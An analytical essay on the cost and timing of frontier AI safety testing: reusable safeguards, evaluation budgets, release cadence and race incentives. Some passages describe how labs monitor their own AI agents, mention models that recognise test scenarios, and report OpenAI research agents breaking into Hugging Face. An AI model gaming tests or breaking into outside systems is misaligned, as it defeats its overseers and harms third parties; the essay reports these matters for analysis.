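Safeguards carry over best from one model to the next. Anthropic's 2024 plan had four layers: rules on who gets access, filters that check requests and answers, slower monitors that analyze conversations afterward, and a procedure for fixing newly discovered jailbreaks. All four sit outside the model, so a lab can reuse them with the next one. They also improve over time, because each attack the monitors catch helps retrain the filters. But a lab has to train each new base model to refuse dangerous requests. Red-teamers then have to attack the new combination of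 model and filters, since a more capable model may reveal more dangerous information when a filter fails.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, as well as Risk Reports that assess all its models together. Under the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff experts draft each Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it before it goes to the board. Software can draft the text, but the approvers still have to read it. Laws require further documents. California's SB 53, for example, requires a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Labs can reuse some of their own work for these documents because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, their voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

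| Work | Repeat for each version? | What carries over | What machines can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes, unless the lab has cleared a stronger model for the same kind of release | Questions and software, until models outgrow them | Run and score most tests |
| Elicitation | Mostly | Testers' know-how | Much of the trial and error |
| Alignment tests | Yes | Scenarios, until models recognize them | Run thousands of cases and sort the results |
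| Red-teaming | Yes, for the new mix of model and safeguards | Known attacks | Replay old attacks and try variations |
| Safeguards | Training inside the model, for a new base; filters need only adjustment | Filters, monitors and access rules | Most daily operation |
| Outside testing | Yes | Contracts, secure access and testers' tools | Run tests, but not replace independent judgment |
| System card and required reports | Yes for the card; one Risk Report can cover several versions | Structure and descriptions of threats | Draft, but not approve |

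### Fixed money and fixed days

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a model's revenue when the model sells for less time. Suppose a model brings in $250 million a month and needs $100 million of safety work. The safety work costs 6.7% of revenue if the model sells for six months, and 1.7% if it sells at the same rate for two years.

For a whole lab, let *A* be the yearly cost of everything it builds once and reuses, *v* the cost of the work it repeats for each version, *n* the number of versions a year and *Y* its yearly revenue. Then

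safety work's share of revenue = (*A* + *nv*) / *Y*

Only *nv* grows when the lab releases more often, and for a lab as large as Anthropic, even *nv* is small relative to revenue. A $100 million programme is 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. If nothing carried over between versions and Anthropic spent $100 million on each of six versions a year, the total would be about 0.9% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

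A fixed delay also takes up a larger share of a shorter model life. A 30-day step that can't overlap with other work takes 16% of a six-month life and 4% of a two-year one, as long as rivals determine the date on which that life ends. Some models could soon face such a step, since a White House framework would give federal officials up to 30 days to review them before wider release, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026).

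If Anthropic's revenue doubled, the $100 million programme would fall to 0.3% of a quarter's revenue, but the 30-day step would still take 30 days and would cost twice as much in lost sales. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $5.6 billion a month, if a new version would add 10%, a 30-day delay costs about $560 million in sales, more than five times the cost of the whole programme. Anthropic could then spend another $100 million to finish ten days sooner and still come out ahead, even at a 60% margin.

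A lab in that position should be willing to pay for more testers, chips and automation, so a tight safety budget would be a poor explanation for short tests. Tests would stay short only where more spending can't speed up the work, or where managers don't think the extra testing is worthwhile.

### What evaluations cost

Labs publish few figures on what safety work costs. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research and described the returns on that spending as unclear. The human evaluators OpenAI had standing by for GPT-4o cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model.

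Automated work can be cheaper still. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which nine AI agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings on an open-ended safety research problem. The agents closed 97% of a measured performance gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. Nine agents working in parallel would take less than four days to complete those hours. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week.

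The problem suited automation because it had a score that showed the agents whether they were getting closer to a solution. Many release decisions have no such score, because someone still has to judge whether a model that behaved well had noticed it was being tested.

Anthropic monitors its own AI agents mostly with software and sends a few cases to people. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. If the number of agents doubled, Anthropic could add chips to run the automated checks, but its staff would have to read twice as many cases or let the software decide more of them. This example is internal monitoring, but testers who run thousands of automated trials before a release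 face the same choice.

### Scarce chips and scarce people

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that about 6% of the computing the company used for AI research between 13 and 20 July went to safety work. For research that AI systems drove themselves, the share was about 12%. If the 6% covers both kinds of research, the safety share of the other research must have been below 6%.

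Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figures cover one week that Anthropic chose, and outsiders have not checked them, though Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such measures.

The 6% doesn't show how much testing each model gets, since it includes long-term research that isn't tied to a particular release. A small share also doesn't prove neglect, because testing a model usually takes far less computing than training it. A list of the safety experiments that staff wanted to run but couldn't would be better evidence.

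Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of computing on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, it came to about $350 million, or 2% of revenue, which Anthropic could afford to double.

The lab may not have had spare chips, though. If the total is fixed, raising the safety share from 6% to 12% cuts the share left for other research from 94% to 88%, so other research loses just over 6% of its computing power. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's computing spending grows about fourfold a year. If its computing power grows at the same rate, other research would be back to its old level in about 17 days. The lab would stay about 17 days behind, but it would not lose another 17 days with each new model.

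In its prospectus, Anthropic blames shortages of both money and other resources. The Indian Express reports that safety research competes with model development for limited computing, money and skilled researchers. But Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so lack of money can't be what stops it from hiring another testing team. The cost may be a bigger burden for OpenAI, which lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. People who tested o3 complained that they had fewer resources as well as less time.

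Anthropic also warns investors that using AI in its own research may advance its models' capabilities faster than it can develop and check safety measures for them, according to the filing quoted by the Arizona Daily Star. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports another warning, that new models could come too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them. These warnings are weak evidence about current practice. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks, and Anthropic has a legal reason to mention anything that might go wrong.

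Anthropic's record under its own rules is better evidence. Its first policy, in 2023, required full evaluations at least every three months. Anthropic found that this led teams to test often rather than test thoroughly or improve their methods. One round finished three days late, and Anthropic says the delay produced better evaluations. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The choice to allow more time suggests that skilled staff time was scarcer than money.

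### When does a new version need new tests?

The 2024 rule had a second trigger, a fourfold rise in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. To see how often that would happen, take an example from the April edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which computing grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year. The time it takes to grow by a factor of *k* is

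ln *k* / ln 9 years

A fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would come first. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the threshold at a twofold rise, which would take 3.8 months at the same pace. Anthropic released six versions of Claude Opus 4 in about a year, so if full assessments were six months apart, each could cover about three versions.

Both labs have since moved from numerical thresholds to judgment. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers a new or updated model if it has a plausible chance of reaching a danger level that existing safeguards don't address. This can include a small update that unexpectedly makes a model more capable. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and may assess similar models together. It adds a separate analysis for a public release only if the model is "significantly more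 capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analyzed.

The choice of comparison matters when upgrades are small. In the April edition, Anthropic compared a new model with those in its latest Risk Report. Since May, it has also compared new models with those it analyzed in a system card. Suppose each version is 10% more capable than the one before, and a lab treats a 25% improvement as significant. The third version is 33% more capable than the starting model, which is a significant improvement, but if each version's system card resets the comparison, no version ever reaches 25%. Resetting is harmless if each card contains a thorough analysis, but not if each one mainly argues that little has changed since the last.

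The periodic Risk Report should catch such a drift, but perhaps late. Each report covers models as of a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication, and the next may be six months away. A version released just after the cutoff could be out for nearly seven months before a Risk Report covers it. Over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from versions no more than six months old, so a version could earn most of its money before that report, while its system card is the only published account of its risks.

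Outside review takes even longer. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. METR (2026) posted its review of one section of the February report on 8 May, about three weeks after Anthropic had released Opus 4.7. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a survey that was small and badly suited to the question. Using one analysis for many versions saves work, but if that analysis is weak, all of them are poorly covered.

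The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which labs can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is also meant to reduce the safety work for small upgrades. A developer has to report on a powerful new model's risks before selling it in the EU, and update the report if later changes undermine its reasoning. The developer can do less for a model if it shows that the model is similarly safe or safer than one it has already assessed. For its most capable model, it generally has to update the report at least every six months.

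Rules like these can make frequent small releases safer than rare large ones. A tester who knows the previous version well has less to look for in the next, and problems that customers find in one version can shape the tests for its successor. This works only if the lab tests the first version of each generation thoroughly, since testing of later versions depends on that work. The rules also give the lab a reason to call an upgrade small. The people who decide whether a model is "significantly more capable" work for the lab, which would lose sales if they said yes close to a release date.

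### Do smaller labs carry a heavier burden?

The same safety work takes a larger share of a smaller lab's staff and revenue. A team of 50 safety specialists is less than 1% of Anthropic's staff of about 5,300, a figure Zvi takes from the prospectus, but a quarter of the staff at a 200-person lab. A $100 million programme would be a small item in Anthropic's accounts but would take a fifth of the revenue of a lab with $500 million a year.

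Small labs can use published tests and copy methods that larger labs have paid to develop, but they can't reuse results, because a rival's harmless score on a virology test doesn't show whether their own model is harmless. Lawmakers can also reduce the burden on small labs. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, and California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

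Labs that release open weights can't rely on filters and monitors, the safeguards that carry over best from one model to the next, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. These labs therefore have to find dangerous abilities before release and deal with them inside the model, which is the part of safety work they must repeat most often.

Open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in early 2026, so a small lab may soon release a model with abilities that a large lab tested at length. An exemption based on revenue would spare the small lab much of that testing, although its model could do the same damage.

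## Is it quick replacement or the hope of a final prize that shortens testing?

Large labs can afford the safety work that each release requires. If they still cut testing short, they do it to save time, and the two explanations differ on why time matters so much. One is that a rival will soon replace any finished model, so every week of waiting loses sales. The other is that the first lab to build AGI, or a self-improving AI system, will gain a lead that nobody can close.

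Most of what labs do in public fits both explanations. Theoretical models of races suggest that a final prize leads to deeper cuts in safety, but they can't show which kind of race the labs think they are in. The two explanations lead to different predictions mainly because a lab can use a model internally long before selling it, so delaying the sale doesn't necessarily delay research.

| Situation | If quick replacement drives the hurry | If a final prize drives the hurry |
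|---|---|---|
| A rival launches a better product | The lab brings its next public release forward | The lab speeds up research, and its release dates matter less |
| A strong but risky model is ready | The lab sells it as soon as it can | Staff use it at once, and the sale can wait |
| Tests most likely to shrink | Those before public release | Those before staff start using the model |
| Investment | About as much as expected sales can repay | Well beyond that |
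| A model that will earn no money | Longer testing, because waiting costs little | About the same testing as a paid model |

### Release dates and rivals' launches

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. To meet that date, testers compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. Announcing a product first that week didn't affect any company's chance of building AGI, so the date suggests a commercial motive. But it doesn't show that OpenAI feared its models were losing value, because companies in industries where products are replaced much more slowly also like to upstage a competitor's event.

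DeepSeek released R1, a cheap Chinese open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, and OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, 11 days later. R1 can't have shortened the testing of o3-mini by much, because OpenAI kept to a schedule it had given before R1 came out. In December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said o3-mini would arrive around the end of January. On 17 January he thanked the outside safety testers and said OpenAI had a final version and expected to ship it in a couple of weeks. A week after R1's release, as technology shares fell, Altman called R1 impressive in a post on X and promised to "pull up some releases", which made the release of o3-mini four days later look like a similar rush.

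The evidence on two later releases is less clear. OpenAI may have brought forward the launch of deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. It launched the tool on 2 February and published the system card 23 days later. Altman had expected the full o3 soon after o3-mini, but OpenAI released it on 16 April, 117 days after first showing it. Testers still had only days with it, which the Financial Times attributed to pressure to keep a competitive edge. ARC Prize, which had tested the preview, reported that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model. So testing can be short even when a release is late, if the lab keeps changing the model until near the end.

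The clearest case of a lab responding to a rival came that December. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and about two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that he told staff to pause side projects, such as the Sora video generator, for eight weeks. OpenAI also postponed its advertising work. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Google's launch and 29 days after its own GPT-5.1. According to the Journal, executives overruled some employees who had asked for more time.

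The Journal's account supports the quick-replacement explanation. Altman moved staff to the product that customers were using, which the newspaper described as taking a side in a dispute inside OpenAI over whether to prioritize popular products or ambitious research. A lab that cared only about a final prize would have had little reason to do this. But the employees wanted time to improve the model, and the newspaper didn't report that they wanted more safety tests. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with GPT-5.2 but wasn't the reason for releasing it that week, and that the model had been in development for many months. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's numbers less than he had feared. The fear of losing customers can therefore speed up a release even when few of them leave.

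A release that closely follows a rival's is weak evidence by itself, because releases are so frequent. Between the end of February 2024 and June 2026, a new model took the top place on Epoch AI's index about once every 50 days. If those launches came at random, the chance of at least one in any period of 23 days would be

1 − e^(−23/50) ≈ 37%

Many important models never rank first, so the chance that some notable model launched in the previous three weeks is even higher. OpenAI's internal decisions are better evidence than launch dates.

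Anthropic states the commercial pressure more directly in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the company told investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. It also has a few very large customers to lose. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

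A company has legal reasons not to mislead investors about what its sales depend on, so this is good evidence that Anthropic sees frequent releases as a commercial need. But frequent releases don't necessarily leave less time for testing, because a lab can develop several models at once. If it develops three at a time and releases one every two months, each can still spend six months in development. The danger is that one team of testers has to work on all three.

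### What lab leaders say about a prize

The leaders of several labs have said that an early lead could become permanent. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic had told investors it expected companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay written days after R1 appeared, Dario Amodei argued that AI systems would eventually help to make better ones, so a country's temporary lead might be "parlayed into a durable advantage". He played down R1 itself as roughly what one would expect from falling costs. Altman drew a different lesson from R1 and, unlike Amodei, promised to bring products forward.

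By February 2026 Amodei expected three or four companies to share the market, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 pitch's forecast of a permanent lead. That forecast hasn't come true so far either, since OpenAI and Anthropic were still overtaking each other in November 2026. But what labs believed when they set their schedules matters more here than whether they were right. A lab that in 2023 expected a permanent lead had a reason to hurry.

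Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stated this reasoning plainly on the Access podcast in September 2025. He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk if superintelligence arrived earlier than expected. The argument doesn't require much confidence that superintelligence is close. If the wasted money would be $200 billion and arriving late would cost Meta $2 trillion, the spending is worthwhile as long as the chance that speed decides the outcome is above 10%.

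Meta is an informative case because it earned very little from selling models at the time. It gave away its Llama models and made its money from advertising, so a fall in what its models could earn would hardly have affected its accounts. Zuckerberg still wanted to hurry, but he was talking about data centers, which a company can build quickly while testing its models slowly. Meta may also have had an ordinary commercial motive, to protect its advertising business from AI products that could draw people away.

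Lab leaders also have reasons to exaggerate. Talk of a huge prize attracts investors and researchers, so a lab's spending is better evidence of what it believes than its leaders' statements are.

### Does the spending require a prize?

The newsletter Cabot Wealth compares Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments with its $33.2 billion of revenue in nine months, and says the spending is increasingly an all-or-nothing bet. It argues that commitments on that scale show the company is trying to build superintelligence and isn't concerned about profit in the next few years.

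But nearly $450 billion of that total falls due by the end of 2030, and ordinary growth could cover it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by about 22% a year for the cumulative amount through 2030 to match the $450 billion. That would leave nothing for staff or other expenses, so a fairer test keeps computing at 58% of revenue, its third-quarter share. Revenue would then have to grow by about 50% a year, reaching roughly $380 billion a year by the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter alone, but the company will also sign more contracts, which would raise the growth it needs.

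Cabot Wealth doubts this growth will come, because Anthropic's own case studies show small gains outside software and the life sciences. PayPal's sales staff, for example, save 45 minutes a week. But that is almost 2% of a 40-hour week, and Anthropic values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year. If they all saved as much time, the savings would be worth about $750 billion a year. Anthropic would have to share that with customers and competing labs, so it would probably need larger savings to earn $380 billion.

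The spending is risky, but a lab that expected only to sell a useful product to many more people could also have chosen it. Anthropic told investors that the supply of computing is likely to be the main limit on demand for advanced AI, which gives it a commercial reason to reserve chips early. OpenAI's heavy losses are somewhat better evidence of a belief in something beyond current sales. But investors also funded Uber's losses for 14 years, and few people thought the first company to perfect taxi booking would gain a lead that no rival could close.

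### Closing the loop

Zvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, or "closes the loop". This looks like the best evidence for the prize explanation, because a lab whose models design better models might pull away from everyone else.

But the threat in that claim is an ordinary commercial one, that customers will leave for a lab that improves its models faster. A lab could therefore pursue self-improvement because its current models lose value so quickly, even if it expected several labs to succeed at about the same time. In that case, nobody would win a lasting lead and every model would lose its value sooner. Amodei allowed for something like this in February, when he said that AI systems able to build AI systems might let anyone make a good model.

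Both quick replacement and the hope of a final prize are bad for testing. CBS News reports Anthropic's warning that its models could pass flaws on to the models they help build, and that such flaws might be "difficult to detect or remediate". David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges its safety measures could slow its capability gains compared with rivals that don't adopt similar limits. A slowdown would matter whether Anthropic is racing for customers or for a final prize.

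A model that helps to build its successor can do harm as soon as staff start using it for research, and tests before the public release come too late to prevent that.

### Strong models that labs keep from sale

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, but didn't offer it to the public. Instead, the company used the model with partners to find and close security flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since late February. The prize explanation predicts this pattern, in which a lab uses its best model and delays selling it.

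Anthropic gave a different reason for the delay, saying that attackers could use the model's hacking skills. The delay alone is not enough to tell which reason applied. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, and large models are expensive to run, which may have contributed. It still earned some income from the model by charging partners five times Claude Opus 4.6's price per token once they had used their free credits.

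The delay is clearer evidence that the pressure to sell has limits. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when it held Mythos Preview back. Customers were apparently content to buy weaker models, at least while no rival was selling a much better one. A lab in that position can wait, so the loss of value can't have forced it to hurry.

Anthropic has since found a way to sell most of such a model's abilities to the public while restricting the rest. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one underlying model, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anyone can buy Fable, while only vetted organizations can use Mythos, for cybersecurity and biomedical research. A lab interested only in internal use wouldn't need a public version, so selling one suggests that Anthropic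 wants the revenue and thinks it can filter out the worst risks.

The prize explanation predicts that testing will be shortest before a lab's own staff get a model. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour alignment review before an early version went into wide use inside the company. Outside testers had only three working days with Opus 4.6, but Anthropic said it had never before held a review like the 24-hour one ahead of internal use. The lack of earlier reviews fits the prize explanation better than quick replacement, because no customer was waiting. It also fits simple habit, because labs had much less reason to think their own staff's use of a model was dangerous until models could do long tasks on their own.

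OpenAI has also withheld a model. In October 2026 it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, The Next Web reported. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and Altman said the company wouldn't release a model that strong in mathematics for many months. In both cases OpenAI showed the ability long before selling it. The withheld model could be unfinished, too expensive to serve or still in safety testing, and publishing its results brings attention from investors and researchers. The manuscripts aren't AI research, so they don't show that OpenAI is using the model to build the next one.

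Some models that look withheld are awaiting release. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, and four weeks later Zvi described it as still in its evaluation period. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training one powerful model over security concerns, which neither quick replacement nor the hope of a final prize would lead us to expect.

### Paid models, free models and eight labs

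The closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison is OpenAI's handling of two models in 2025, one paid and one free. In April its testers had only days with o3, the paid model. In July Altman postponed the free, open-weight model, saying the company needed time for more safety tests, and OpenAI released it as gpt-oss 25 days later, on 5 August. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model on biology and hacking to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with it, the kind of test that the o3 sources said the company had skipped.

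OpenAI gave more testing time to its open-weight model, which would earn nothing directly, than to o3, although its beliefs about AGI were the same. Quick replacement, unlike a belief in a prize, predicts that difference. But Altman also said the open-weight model needed more time because nobody can take back weights once they are public. OpenAI can add a filter to o3 after release, but not to a file on someone else's computer, so testers should spend longer on an open-weight model even if money plays no part. The comparison supports quick replacement only to the extent that OpenAI would have tested o3 for longer had it been free to use but still on OpenAI's own servers, and nobody can observe that.

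Comparing labs is harder. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published two editions of its *AI Safety Index* in 2025. A panel of outside experts graded companies in six areas, including risk assessment and planning for catastrophic risk, on a scale where a C is 2 and a D is 1. The experts used public documents and a questionnaire that not every company returned.

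| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | How it offered its main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | Sold access, kept the weights |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | Sold access, kept most weights |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | Sold access, kept the weights of its best models |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | Sold access, released some older weights |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 1.12 | Released weights |
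| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | Released weights |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | Released weights |
| Alibaba | – | 0.98 | Released many weights to support its cloud business |

In December, the four companies that mainly sold access to their models averaged 2.06, compared with 1.06 for the four that released weights. Weights that anyone can run are the closest thing to a commodity in this market, so the gap could mean that companies with thin profit margins spend less on safety. The July edition found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm.

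The index can't show whether belief in a final prize affects testing, because it includes no companies that don't seek such a prize to compare against. By 2025, the leaders of all eight companies had named AGI or superintelligence as a goal. Even Alibaba, which seems the most likely exception, called AGI its primary objective that February.

Other differences between the companies could also explain the gap. Three of the four that released weights are Chinese. China requires security assessments before many public releases, and a panel looking for published frameworks may give companies little credit for them. Published reports are also an imperfect guide to testing. DeepSeek's paper on R1, which Nature published in September 2025, nearly eight months after the model's release, included safety evaluations that hadn't accompanied the release. The top three companies were also closest to the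 frontier, and Bobtcheff and colleagues would expect trailing competitors to hurry more.

xAI is the most useful company in the table. It sold access to closed models, as Anthropic did, and Elon Musk talks about superintelligence as much as anyone. Its model cards and tests earned it less than half of Anthropic's score in both editions. Two labs with similar incentives can therefore make very different choices about safety, so neither kind of reward settles how much a lab tests. The people who run the lab still make that choice.

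### Investors, staff and governments

Fundraising gives labs another reason to hurry, since a company about to sell shares would like to have a new product to show. It probably didn't bring Anthropic's November release forward by much, though. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and set the price range for its shares the next day, hoping to receive about $84.6 billion from the listing and a private sale. But the release came 69 days after Fable 5.1, and Opus 4.7 had followed Opus 4.6 after 70, so Anthropic seems to have kept to its usual interval.

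Investors respond strongly to short-term growth. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, after it disclosed some financial details. A sell-off in technology shares explains part of that fall. Even so, a weak quarter can reduce a lab's valuation by far more than the sales it loses, which gives the lab a reason to avoid a quarter without a major release.

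That pressure doesn't depend on a final prize. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called a winner-take-all market unlikely, partly because most large investors will buy shares in all the leading AI companies, but added that momentum matters at the margins and that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting. Garfinkle's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026) presented the listing as a race with OpenAI, which has since decided not to list this year. Altman called a 2026 listing "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026), while Yeni Safak reports that OpenAI wants to see how the market receives Anthropic first.

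Anthropic's managers can resist shareholders more easily than managers at most companies. The seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust of people with no financial stake will elect most of the board. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it must balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, and against its purpose of developing AI responsibly. These arrangements allow the managers to delay a release but don't ensure that they will want to. Founders and employees own shares too, and Tom's Hardware notes that a listing would let some staff sell theirs.

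Competition for staff gives labs a reason to stay at the frontier, because researchers want to work on the best models, and a reason to be careful, because some leave when they think a lab is careless. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic. His complaint is evidence from an insider that products were the problem, but he didn't say whether OpenAI feared losing customers or wanted more of them.

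Selling models can also give a lab a reason to test them. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can control and understand, so commercial success follows from building safe AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has an interest in making this argument, and it is more convincing for everyday faults than for rare catastrophes, because customers can't notice the risk of a rare catastrophe.

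OpenAI has long defended frequent releases as a safety measure. Altman's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023) argued that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems gives people and institutions time to adapt. A lab that believed this would release often even with no competitors. But OpenAI held this belief both when GPT-4's testers had up to six months and when o3's testers had days, so the belief can't explain why testing got shorter. It may explain why managers didn't think a short test mattered much.

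Rivalry between countries is another argument for speed. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking, citing DeepSeek. Such claims may affect how much testing governments require, but they can't explain the one-week tests of GPT-4o, which happened eight months before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition a public worry.

Between 2023 and 2025, leads shortened, investment rose, labs expected AGI sooner and Chinese models improved. Because these pressures all grew at once, a chart of shrinking test windows would fit any of them. But none of them explains why METR had more time to test GPT-5 in August 2025, when it got four weeks, than it had in April, when competition was no stronger.

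### Sales that pay for the prize

The two explanations may both be right about the same lab, because sales pay for the research that might win the prize. Suppose a lab loses gross profit of *g* for each month it delays a release. It spends *S* a month on research, and without that money it falls behind. Each month behind lowers its chance of winning by *p*, and the prize is worth *V*. Waiting *T* months then costs

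cost = *gT* + *pV* · (*gT*/*S*) = *gT*(1 + *pV*/*S*)

Anthropic spent about $1.6 billion a month on research and development in the first half of 2026. At that rate, if the prize is worth $1 trillion and each month behind lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, a lost dollar of gross profit counts as about seven. The size of the prize and the one-point drop are invented, but they show how a modest belief in a prize could make a lab treat an ordinary loss of sales as much more serious.

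The second term applies only if lost sales reduce research. Anthropic held $131.9 billion at the end of September, so losing $560 million in sales, the earlier estimate for a 30-day delay, would use up 0.4% of that. A delay may even free some research capacity, since chips that aren't serving the new model's customers can run experiments. OpenAI is making heavy losses, so it depends more on impressing customers and investors. If this reasoning is right, the same belief in a prize should make OpenAI hurry its releases more than Anthropic does. The code red is consistent with that, but it is only one episode.

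Amodei hopes that Anthropic's size will help him influence the direction of the industry, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). This gives him a reason to want a strong position apart from sales or a private prize. A lab that thinks its rivals are careless will mind losing to them more. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this corresponds to a higher *e*, which makes teams cut safety more. Concern about safety can therefore add to the pressure to hurry, although Amodei says Anthropic's record shows that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially.

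The prize also affects how fast models lose value. In Zhang and Zhang's theory, one lab's investment lowers the value of every other lab's models. Investors who expect an enormous final reward will pay for more training, and for prices below cost, than current sales would support. Better models then arrive sooner, and each model brings in revenue for less time. Quick replacement could therefore be the immediate reason OpenAI's managers shorten a test, even though belief in a prize, including their competitors' belief, caused the quick replacement. If investors lost that belief and OpenAI had to fund itself from sales, it would spend less on new models, and Anthropic's and Google's models would probably keep their customers for longer.

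## What happened when labs slowed down, and could they do so together?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back a finished model, a training run or a set of risky experiments, so the quick replacement of models still left them some room to wait. Incidents and security fears prompted most of these delays, and none followed a change in the market. The delays therefore give a rough measure of how much a lab loses when it waits without having planned to.

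### OpenAI's pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. On 7 August it announced that Astra, a different model, might be dangerously good at hacking and that it would slow Astra's development until safeguards were ready. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

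OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, at first opening the model's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers.

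OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not publish a total. Fortune (2026) reported outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing used to investigate the attack, which is trivial for a company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue. Work on customer products continued during the pause, and sales grew by nearly half that quarter. Price cuts probably explain part of that growth, but the pause did no visible damage.

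The new monitoring causes a more lasting slowdown. OpenAI's software now checks what the most capable models do while they train or take tests with tools, and the company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed for the inference it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI can do only five-sixths as much of that work, so every twelve weeks it loses as much of it as it would in a two-week pause.

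Postponing a release doesn't necessarily give every tester more time, and outside testers gained little from the August delay. OpenAI used the delay to isolate its training systems, extend its monitoring and strengthen Astra's refusals, while Apollo still had only three days with a near-final version.

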